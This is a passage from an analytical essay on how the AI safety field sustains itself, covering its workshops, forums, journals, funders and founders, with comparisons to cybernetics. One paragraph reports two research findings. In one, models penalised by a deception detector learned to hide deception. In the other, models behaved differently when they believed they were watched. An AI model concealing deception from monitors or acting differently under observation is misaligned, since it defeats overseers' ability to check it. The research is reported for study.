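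A sequel followed in 2017 at Asilomar in California. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The organizers posted talks only if the speakers approved, according to the Future of Life Institute's *BAI 2017*. They also drafted principles for AI. The Institute says they began with ideas from published reports, surveyed the attendees, revised the list and then had small groups discuss it at the meeting. Only the guests could change the Asilomar principles before they were made public.

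The nearest current equivalent is the Alignment Workshops, a series run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022. More than 300 researchers attended the December 2025 workshop in San Diego, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). FAR.AI scheduled it just before NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and ran a workshop in Seoul the following July alongside ICML, another such conference. These are large gatherings for a field in which McAleese counted about 1,100 people, although that count probably excludes some of the attendees.

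| Meeting | People | How they got in | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | 150 | Invitation | Asilomar principles, talks that speakers released |
| San Diego Alignment Workshop, December 2025 | Over 300 | Expression of interest, then selection | Written summary, recordings |
| Seoul Alignment Workshop, July 2026 | Nearly 200 | Expression of interest, then selection | Written summary |
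| ILIAD, August 2026 | 150–200 planned | Application | Sessions led by participants; the 2025 meeting had proceedings |

FAR.AI lets anyone ask to attend its events through an expression-of-interest form linked from its *Events* page, although at least one smaller workshop in 2026 was by invitation only. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (kyungeunlim, 2026) describes how a newcomer from physics applied to the London workshop in March 2026 while on a training fellowship. About four people from the fellowship got in, roughly 15 percent of those who applied. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that even people already selected for a fellowship had a good chance of being turned away.

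The newcomer found people at the workshop surprisingly willing to talk, and had three or four scheduled conversations a day and many unplanned ones. Two people independently recommended the same expert, who criticized the project in detail. Another researcher proposed a possible collaboration. The newcomer then announced the workshop on LinkedIn as a sign that a career change was "going somewhere". By contrast, nobody seems to have attended the Macy conferences in order to change fields.

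The London and Seoul workshops were off the record by default, including messages on the event's app. Journalists could attend if they wore badges, but could report a conversation only with the participant's explicit consent. Speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record, according to the program pages for the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) and the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Many did, and within about three weeks of the Seoul meeting FAR.AI had published a summary of about twenty talks with the speakers' names. The private part is mostly the conversation between talks, which conferences in any field rarely record.

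The speaker lists show a recurring core, though a much looser one than the Macy group's. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield spoke in both San Diego and London. Stephen Casper of MIT and Chris Cundy of FAR.AI spoke in San Diego and Seoul. But most of the Seoul speakers, including researchers from Alibaba and from Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China, had not been on the San Diego program.

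In its summary of the Seoul meeting, also titled *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI acknowledges that the program could be mistaken for a survey of unrelated problems. The organizers thought the talks shared a need for trustworthy measurements and enforceable standards. Organizers tend to find a theme in their own events, so this is weak evidence of coherence. Two of the talks are better evidence. Cundy trained models with a penalty whenever a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity, and found that a heavier penalty mostly taught them to hide the deception. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan compared how models behave when they believe someone is watching and when they don't, and found that the difference grew with the stated chance of being watched. Both researchers asked whether a safety test still works once a model has a reason to defeat it, and each could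 run the other's experiment. The mathematicians and psychoanalysts at the Macy meetings did not have a common object of study like this.

### Open conferences and a new journal

Some AI safety meetings are much easier to get into. The third Technical AI Safety Conference, in Oxford in May 2026, was free and open to people with no research experience, according to AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events*. FAR.AI also streams a weekly seminar from Berkeley.

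ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, is more open than a private workshop but less open than an online forum. According to ILIAD's *Announcing*, people have to apply, but tickets are free, some participants get help with travel, and any attendee can propose and lead a session. Macy guests, by contrast, needed a core member to invite them. ILIAD also planned a call for papers and peer-reviewed proceedings for its 2025 meeting.

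General AI conferences are open in another way, because anyone can submit a paper and reviewers decide whether to accept it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) now has a special track on alignment, whose papers have their own section in the proceedings (AAAI, 2026). AAAI's *AIA track oral talks* (2025) lists talks for January 2026 on topics ranging from a dataset of flawed reasoning to systems for reporting AI incidents. One talk was about "polarity-aware probing", a proposed measure of alignment in language models that had also been presented in a short talk in San Diego the month before. The invited and open meetings evidently share some research. The track gives safety researchers a good place to publish, but AAAI's members could drop it if their interests changed.

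Alignment research has also had its own journal, the Alignment Journal, since 2026. Its founders argue that traditional journals are slow and unfamiliar with the subject, that machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term capabilities, and that workshops filter papers poorly and don't give researchers a formal publication that helps their careers. The journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

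The journal intends to pay its reviewers, which is unusual. One proposed schedule starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review is early, against a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, sent in a week early, would earn $600. The organizers tried a simpler version on ILIAD's 2025 proceedings, at a cost of about $850 a paper. The first reports came quickly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors afterwards. One reviewer of each accepted paper also wrote a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses.

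The Alignment Journal has a narrow scope. It requires a paper's main claim to remain significant even without the particular model, dataset or benchmark used. Its editors will normally reject benchmark papers without review, and they are unlikely to consider papers on governance. Much of the work presented in Seoul would therefore be ineligible. This may be sensible, since focusing on a narrow question helped information theory last, but it means the journal can set standards for only part of AI safety.

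The Alignment Journal's editors are also trying to settle who controls it. The eight senior editors have authority to decide on papers and to appoint and remove one another, and the journal expects to become an independent nonprofit. A similar arrangement might have helped the American Society for Cybernetics before it lost its journal to the publisher. For now, the Alignment Journal belongs to a parent organization and relies on donations.

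The founders have since noticed another specialist periodical, Mirror, in which language models do and write up all the research on how language models work internally. Alignment Journal readers were asked whether they found Mirror useful. It may produce good findings, but it won't help a young researcher who needs publications to get a job.

### How the forums publish and rank work

Much of AI safety's discussion takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a general forum about reasoning, science and AI. Anyone can open an account, although moderators check new users' first contributions. A post needs no referee's approval and can attract comments within minutes. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently they appear. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. LessWrong users also reconsider older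 posts in an annual review, which gives them a chance to correct early enthusiasm.

The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for technical work, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. New members need "significant trust" from existing members, Transformer reports. They can earn this trust by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong, but having a job in alignment is not enough.

Existing members decide whom to trust in AI safety, as they did at the Macy conferences. But a stranger can earn that trust by writing in public, without knowing anyone first. The forums also keep what people write, including arguments that led to nothing, whereas the first five Macy conferences left almost no record for outsiders to check.

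Karma is a rough way of judging research. It combines whether readers agreed with a post, enjoyed it and thought it important. It favors work that many people can follow, so a technically difficult post can get a low score because few readers could assess it. Established users' votes also count for more, which may favor ideas they already like. The Alignment Journal's founders say that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny but most get no thorough expert review.

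### Groupthink, reinvention and speed

Ahmed and colleagues, then at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made the most detailed study of the AI safety community in 2024, asking how its social, intellectual and organizational habits hold it together. They concluded that several overlapping communities concerned with effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one, with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research supported each other.

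They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company, but keeps reading safety papers on the forums in the evenings. Cybernetics lost people like this when they went into computing or engineering. A forum that people read every week can hold a group together across employers much better than an annual meeting in New York.

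The study maps the community, but it doesn't measure how many people follow the student's path or establish that the group's conclusions are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues started from the forums and their surroundings, so they were likely to find a close-knit community. A machine learning researcher who publishes on safety at conferences and never visits LessWrong would be much less visible.

Transformer's more critical account describes funders, researchers and company staff in the Bay Area and London who work in the same few buildings and are often friends or partners, and warns that such a group may mistake groupthink for truth. Alex Altair, an independent researcher hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet "literally a random person from the internet". Core members of the Macy group may have felt similarly about their guests.

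Some academics also accuse AI safety researchers of reinventing existing work. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of language software, complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability were rediscovering known methods because they ignored mainstream venues. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

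Interpretability researchers in AI safety are accused of reinventing other people's work, whereas in cybernetics it was outsiders who reinvented the field's ideas. Reinventing others' work wastes effort, but it threatens the field's survival less, because the people doing it still have jobs and readers.

Groupthink is harder to test, because people who agree may have been persuaded by the same evidence. One useful sign is whether leading researchers change course when the evidence goes against them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. In San Diego, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told an audience from the same community that his interpretability team had given up its most ambitious goal, a full account of how models work. The team had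 moved to methods it could check on practical tasks, partly because a simple technique had beaten more complicated ones. One team is limited evidence, but its change suggests that insiders can criticize a fashionable program and that its leaders may listen.

The field's own venues have advantages. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models it studied may be out of date. Conference review in machine learning is also a poor standard of comparison, because overworked reviewers have handed so much of the job to ChatGPT that ICML's organizers publicly condemned the practice. Despite the criticism, Transformer's writer credits the forums with detailed, good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues. Comments also usually stay beside the post, so later readers can see the objections as well as the claim.

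But speed doesn't excuse researchers from having someone else check an important result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the 2026 proposal for a code of practice by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, makes a small attempt to measure how often this happens, scoring ten alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers. Nine papers openly discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but all four were about attacking models or making them robust, so such tests were their main subject. Only one met the transparency marker. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

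Navaie calculates a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 27.8 percent for the share of papers that are independently verified, and concludes that such verification can't be common. But ten papers is a tiny sample, and the interval doesn't account for mistakes by the only person who scored them. The marker is also hard for a new paper to meet, since other teams usually replicate a result after it is published. Navaie scored no mainstream machine learning papers for comparison, and describes independent replication as uncommon there too. The pilot is therefore a reason to worry about how well AI safety research is checked, but it doesn't show that the forums or the field's insularity caused the problem.

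The code proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would require at least one independent and deliberately hostile replication of any major safety claim. Authors would publish critics' reports beside the paper, and could withhold dangerous details if they explained why. Forum commenters already do some of this when the right expert happens to read a post, but the code would make someone responsible for it.

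### When cyberneticians went online

Cyberneticians once had an online forum too. In the late 1970s, when the American Society for Cybernetics was holding no meetings, Umpleby won a National Science Foundation grant to connect small research communities by computer. People from the Illinois laboratory and other systems scientists discussed general systems theory on a conferencing system at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. They were one of nine academic groups on the system. Members across the United States and a few in Europe exchanged messages over telephone lines. Their first modems ran at 300 baud, so a page of 3,000 characters took about 100 seconds to arrive.

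The grant paid the long-distance telephone charges. When it ran out after three years, the members were disappointed that their universities would not take over the bills, and the online discussion stopped. According to Umpleby, costs took almost fifteen years to fall far enough for academics to email one another regularly.

The experiment did help revive the society. Umpleby, who had moderated the discussion, says he became the society's president as a result. The society began holding conferences again after a planning meeting in 1980. A few years of regular conversation had kept enough people in touch to rebuild an organization, though a small one.

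AI safety's forums also depend on outside money, but they would be easier to replace. In the 1970s the grant paid for the connection itself, so the cyberneticians could not talk online without it. If LessWrong closed, its users could move to email, chat groups or another website within days. They would lose the moderators and the voting system, and they might lose the archive unless someone agreed to host it. The more lasting lesson from the 1970s is that the cyberneticians' employers, the universities, saw no reason to pay for the conversation because they did not consider it part of anyone's job.

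### Which functions do meetings and forums perform?

Of the six functions that keep a field going, meetings and forums perform recruiting and publishing best. Forums reach people who know nobody in the field. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers say they joined because of the writings of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, much of which first appeared online. Workshops mostly help people who have already taken a first step, as the physicist in London had. The Macy conferences also recruited people, but mainly established scientists who had another profession to return to.

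The forums publish work quickly and keep a record of it, which AI safety does much better than cybernetics did in its first years. Workshops add summaries and recordings. General AI conferences publish formal papers, and the Alignment Journal may eventually do the same for theoretical work.

Meetings and forums do little training on their own. A newcomer can learn a great deal from two days of conversation or a careful comment, but months of supervised research have to come from elsewhere. Perhaps for this reason, Iliad, which runs the ILIAD conferences, trains people separately through a three-month fellowship and four-week courses. MATS and other fellowships do the same on a larger scale.

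The workshops and forums don't provide employment or steady funding either. A workshop can introduce a researcher to an employer or a donor, and the program in San Diego included a panel of leading funders, but even popular forum posts rarely earn their author a salary. If companies, institutes and universities stopped hiring safety researchers, the forums could preserve the ideas and perhaps an enthusiastic amateur community. The American Society for Cybernetics survived in roughly that way.

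Workshops and forums are least reliable at judging work. Forum users often spot mistakes quickly, and their votes help readers decide what to look at first. But how much a post is checked depends on who happens to be interested, and a reputation on LessWrong may mean little to a hiring committee or a government official. Macy participants relied on their home disciplines to judge their work. AI safety researchers can now earn a reputation within their own community, but many will still need to present at a machine learning conference to be recognized outside it.

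## How exposed is AI safety to the decisions of a few funders?

The Macy Foundation paid for conferences where cyberneticians could talk to one another, but neither Umpleby nor *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) mentions any professorship, laboratory or student grant from it. The participants kept their jobs when the conferences ended in 1953, but the foundation had created nothing permanent for another sponsor to take over.

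The foundation also had its own aims. *Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?* (Sadowski, 2023) reviews a book by the historian Bernard Geoghegan, who argues that the Macy, Rockefeller and Ford foundations wanted science to supply technical solutions to social problems such as crime and unrest. This may help explain why a medical charity paid for anthropologists to meet engineers. The foundation's interest in cybernetics could end for reasons that had little to do with the science, even if it didn't control the discussion.

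### How the Illinois laboratory lost its money

Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory paid salaries and trained students, almost entirely with outside money. Müller lists its 25 grants from 1958 to 1974. Seventeen came from the armed forces, eleven of them from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The University of Illinois covered only a fraction of the costs, and even the secretary's salary had to come out of research grants.

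This arrangement gave von Foerster great freedom for about a decade. It ended when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research money to projects with a direct military use, and none of the laboratory's projects qualified. A second essay, Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, adds that the Air Force office closed its information sciences section at about the same time, and that the two civilian officers who had supported the laboratory's work, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, lost their positions. They had just told Ernst von Glasersfeld, a University of Georgia researcher with three employees and a contract from the same section, that his contract would be renewed with more money. He came back from vacation to a telegram saying that there had been no money since December.

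Von Foerster spent the next four years looking for replacement funding. In July 1970 he wrote that he was in Washington nearly every second week. In February 1972 he asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 over four years, without success. By that August the laboratory had one employee, and he was paying her himself. His last grant came from a small San Francisco foundation, which he had asked for $16,000. In 1974 he arranged to retire, although twelve graduate students had not yet finished their degrees, and the laboratory closed two years later.

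Reviewers' reports on von Foerster's late proposals suggest that a lack of funding was not the only cause of the decline, although Müller concludes that it was. One reviewer criticized the physiology, another the choice of programming language and a third the social value of the project. A fourth called the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* also notes that most American funding agencies were unfamiliar with the laboratory's approach to cognition. The loss of military money started the crisis, but the laboratory might have survived if researchers in another discipline had recognized its work as part of their field.

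### Who pays for AI safety

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The best public overview of the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a small funder. Manifund last updated it on November 1. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, and those for 2026 are mostly plans.

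| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Main weakness in the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Omits unpublished grants; may include some work outside AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate, with no published list of grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2026 target comes from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026 figure is a ceiling that covers other causes |
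| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100M | 2026 figure is a target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Includes some other causes; omits three small 2026 rounds |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | First round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Rough estimates |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | Some 2026 figures extrapolate from part of a year |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | Some money appears twice |

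Coefficient's own figures are narrower, covering only technical safety, security and building up the field. On these areas, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

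The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. He was its only funder in 2025, when about 86 percent of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him and supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main round. Both men are also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons. A researcher with grants from all three organizations might therefore have only two important donors.

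The smaller funders matter out of proportion to the amounts they give, because they often support individuals and new projects. They can also be short-lived. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. Another foundation announced that it would give AI safety $20 million a year, but Manifund reports that the money does not seem to have arrived.

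Manifund's table leaves out most of what governments and AI companies spend. Some of this money reaches outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute runs a research fund of over £27 million, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. But the companies spend much more on their own staff, and governments spend much more on their own institutes.

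People who have grown rich from AI could soon give more than everyone in the table. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. If AI safety received 1 percent of that sum each year, it would get about as much as Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Nobody has promised this, and the donors also care about other causes, such as global health. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

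The value of such promises can change quickly. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) valued those shares at $48 billion in October. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth $75 billion. A fall in AI shares could reduce their value just as quickly.

### An effective number of funders

Most of the more than 800 funders listed in Manifund's database of AI safety grants since 2007 give very little, so counting them greatly understates how much the field depends on a few of them. A better measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. If two funders each give half, the index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Its inverse, 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, is the effective number of funders. If one of them gives 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the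 index is 0.82 and the effective number falls to about 1.2.

In 2025 the eight funders with known giving in Manifund's table gave about $566 million. Coefficient gave $409 million of this, or 72 percent. Longview gave 11 percent, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 6 percent, Macroscopic 5 percent, and the other four gave the rest. The squares of the eight shares add up to a concentration index of about 0.54, of which Coefficient accounts for 0.522. The effective number of funders is the inverse of the index, or 1.8. With Coefficient's own narrower figure of $351 million, the effective number would be 2.0.

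Adding companies and governments requires some guesswork. An estimate can start from the count of about 373 safety staff at four AI companies, 200 of them at OpenAI. It assumes that each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, and that the 173 outside OpenAI are divided equally among the other three companies. It also includes $50 million a year for Nvidia's promise and an assumed $100 million for all governments together.

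| Funders included | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable funders, 2025 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Charitable funders without Coefficient, 2025 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| Charitable funders, 2026 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Charitable funders without Coefficient, 2026 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| Charitable funders, companies and governments, 2026 | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| The same, with AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation as one funder | 0.27 | 3.7 |

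The effective number of funders rises when Coefficient is removed because the remaining money is more evenly spread, but in 2025 the field would have lost 72 percent of the money in the table. The index measures only how concentrated the funding is, so it has to be read alongside the total. Without Coefficient, the total looks much better in 2026, when the other funders expect to give $852 million, about 50 percent more than the whole group gave in 2025. But most of that depends on plans, the largest of which is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million.

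The company figures are even less certain. If each employee costs $2 million instead of $1 million, the effective number of funders, with companies and governments included, rises from 4.7 to 5.6. Most of this extra money is also unavailable to outsiders. A company can pay its own safety team for years without replacing a nonprofit's lost grant.

Counting funders separately can understate exposure, because one event can affect several of them at once. The Illinois laboratory's 25 grants came from nine sponsors, and the effective number of sponsors was 2.6, measured by number of grants (Müller gives no amounts). But the Mansfield Amendment applied to the Air Force, the Navy and the Army, and counting the three services as one funder lowers the effective number to 2.1. The last row of the table makes a similar adjustment for AI money, since a crash in AI shares could hurt the companies and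 the OpenAI Foundation together. A crash would also shrink the fortunes of the new Anthropic donors, who are not in the table yet.

Individual organizations can be more exposed than the field. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026, after one of $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, is using the money to roughly triple its capacity. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. This broader base gives FAR.AI more time to adjust if one of them withdraws its support.

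### What happened when FTX collapsed

AI safety has already lost one major funder in a matter of days. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It planned to give at least $100 million that year to AI safety and other causes, and by September it had committed about $160 million. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments.

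Grantees who were still waiting for their money lost it. Those who had already received it could still owe it a year later, even if they had spent it properly, because FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to recover gifts on behalf of the exchange's creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said it would return a grant of $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism organizations, eventually agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

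FTX's collapse also affected people who had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply for help, but until January 2023 it paused most new commitments in the part of its program that included AI safety. With less money available overall, it had to decide how much stricter to be about what it funded.

FTX's largest payment connected with AI safety, a $500 million investment in Anthropic earlier in 2022, caused much less trouble. Because FTX had bought shares, Anthropic kept the cash, and the bankruptcy estate later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion. An organization can survive an investor's bankruptcy more easily than a donor's, but few nonprofits have shares to sell.

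The field as a whole grew from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025 by McAleese's estimates, though these cannot show whether it shrank in between. The collapse is also seriously flawed as a natural experiment because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the resulting attention to AI probably attracted donors and recruits who would otherwise have stayed away.

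FTX's collapse is good evidence of how a funder's failure hurts its grantees, but it tells us little about how well the field would cope with losing Coefficient. In 2022, Open Philanthropy could still take on some of the stranded projects. No funder in Manifund's table could do the same for Coefficient's grantees, since the next largest expects to give only a quarter as much.

### Speed, early bets and blind spots

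A large funder with few people to consult can act quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an AI safety institute. A typical Coefficient grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organization under Geoffrey Irving. Raising that much from donors who each give $1 million would mean persuading 160 of them.

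Such funders can also support work before others see its value. Wooster and Swanson did this for the Illinois laboratory, and several ideas developed there later spread to sociology and family therapy. A committee of established neurologists and engineers might well have refused to fund it, as the later reviewers did. Early money for a field that universities long considered eccentric had to come from someone willing to ignore the consensus.

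Coefficient also argues for spending now because organizations need time to hire and plan, so it considers money today more valuable than the same money in two years. It thinks a wave of new donations may come and wants its grantees to be big enough to use the money well. This is reasonable if the donations come, but if they don't, the grantees will have larger payrolls and still depend on the same donor. One grantee, BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Coefficient provided $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

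Concentrated funding can also narrow the range of ideas that get support. According to Transformer, research already gathers in a few clusters. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. It published the criticism anyway, which is mildly reassuring, but a less established critic might hesitate to offend their most likely donor.

Giving more people a say in grants is a partial remedy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators, working in three groups, advised on spending Tallinn's money that year. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, but two of them, Nate Soares of MIRI and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, were also among the twelve. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. These people may be excellent judges, but an applicant they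 misjudge could be turned down by more than one fund.

New donors may not bring new opinions. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, and many of the existing funders do too. Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff would make the field less dependent on one fortune, but not much more varied in outlook. Researchers who evaluate Anthropic's models might also hesitate to accept money from its shareholders. Astralis avoids this problem by refusing donations from major AI companies and their employees.

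The evidence for shared blind spots among funders is weaker than the evidence for financial dependence. Overlapping evaluators and friendships are easy to document, but good projects that every funder rejected are mostly hard to find. Researchers could test for blind spots by following rejected applicants and counting how many later produced important work with money from elsewhere.

### Few large funders or many small ones

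Coefficient studied this question before it became so dominant. In 2016 and 2017, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, its researcher Muehlhauser looked for precedents for building the field of AI risk. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) found that fields had grown under both kinds of funding.

Concentrated patronage worked in American geriatrics. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other programs to focus on medical care for old people, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for research centers, doctoral students and new courses. It also worked with grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, so that schools had a reason to teach the subject even without a grant.

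The conservative legal movement in the United States also relied on a fairly small group of donors. In the movement's early years, they funded regional law firms that often put the interests of local businesses ahead of conservative principles. A report for one of the foundations criticized this strategy in 1980. Several foundations changed course, and by the 1990s they were supporting groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and students. The small number of donors had made it easier for them to share the original mistake, but it also made the mistake easier to correct, since one report could persuade most of them.

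Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly through many small funders. Membership of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, rose from 16,500 in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. But foundations gave early money to almost every new environmental organization of the 1960s and early 1970s, and several depended on it heavily until they had to find other sources. The two movements' success depended less on any funder's plan, and Muehlhauser describes much of it as accidental.

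Funding from a few large donors does not guarantee that a field will grow. Philanthropists sustained cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, for decades, but most scientists remained unconvinced. Muehlhauser also warns that neoliberal economics, which a few large donors did help to succeed, served the interests of big business, which had plenty of money to promote it. AI safety fits business interests less well. AI companies benefit from research that makes their products reliable, but much less from research that gives governments a reason to delay those products.

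These case studies are weak evidence, because Muehlhauser chose many of them for their resemblance to AI risk, investigated most of them quickly, and was studying how fields grow rather than whether they survive a patron's departure. Still, they suggest that the number of donors matters less than what the donors fund. The Hartford Foundation helped create teaching that medical schools had their own reasons to continue, while the Macy Foundation funded conversations that ended when its support did. By that standard, a university post that the university will later pay for protects AI safety better than a larger grant for a nonprofit's running costs.

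AI safety could not easily raise money from members as the environmentalists did. The Sierra Club's members paid for campaigns and wilderness they cared about, but few people will pay an annual subscription for research on neural networks. The closest equivalent is Manifund's website, where anyone can donate to a project. Manifund expects to move about $8 million in 2026, less than half a percent of the total in its table.

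## How much does AI safety depend on its founders?

Losing a founder can hurt a young field as badly as losing a donor. People may depend on a founder for ideas, for connections and money, or for running an organization. One way to test for each kind of dependence is to ask what would happen if the founder changed their mind, quarreled with colleagues or retired. Each of these happened in cybernetics or AI safety, with different results.

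### Wiener, McCulloch and von Foerster

Wiener's fame popularized the word "cybernetics". Many of the ideas in his 1948 book came out of meetings with other people, and Glanville (2023), in a review of the Wiener biography *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, still wonders why Wiener presumed to write it alone. The book's success tied the subject to his name. In Issues in Science and Technology, Auerbach credits Wiener's genius with keeping such a broad label from becoming wholly incoherent. A field that depends on one person in this way is in trouble once that person loses interest or dies, as Wiener did in 1964.

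Wiener was much less useful for raising money. In January 1947 he announced in *The Atlantic Monthly* that he would publish nothing that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he refused to work with government or industry. His biographers, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, argue that these refusals deprived cybernetics of support. Glanville finds this too simple, and also points to cuts in military funding and cyberneticians' neglect of their own subject. The Illinois laboratory's record supports Glanville, since military grants largely funded the laboratory regardless of Wiener's views on them.

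The circle also relied on friendship. In 1951 McCulloch gave up a full professorship in Illinois to become a research associate at MIT, where he hoped to learn formal methods from Wiener. Within about a year Wiener had cut off all contact with him and his group. In *Warren and Walter*, Jerome Lettvin, a member of the group, blames a personal misunderstanding that Wiener's family manipulated. In Conway and Siegelman's biography of Wiener, his wife falsely told him that McCulloch's young colleagues had seduced their daughter. Freeman Dyson, reviewing the biography in The New York Review of Books, points out that this story comes from a single informant, Rosenblueth, who told it ten years later. Glanville has also heard people who knew Wiener dispute it. The effects of the break are clearer than its cause. Wiener gave up his hopes of uniting cybernetics with biology, and Pitts destroyed the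 work he had done under Wiener. The others continued their research, and Andrew (2004), in *Reminiscences of McCulloch and Pitts and some others*, remembers the group's mid-1950s work on the cat's spinal cord as fruitful.

Organizations were even more fragile. Umpleby reports that most cybernetics programs closed when their founders retired or died, but von Foerster's laboratory had lost nearly all its money before he left.

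### Yudkowsky and MIRI

AI safety's closest equivalent to Wiener is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing drew many of today's researchers into the field. He founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

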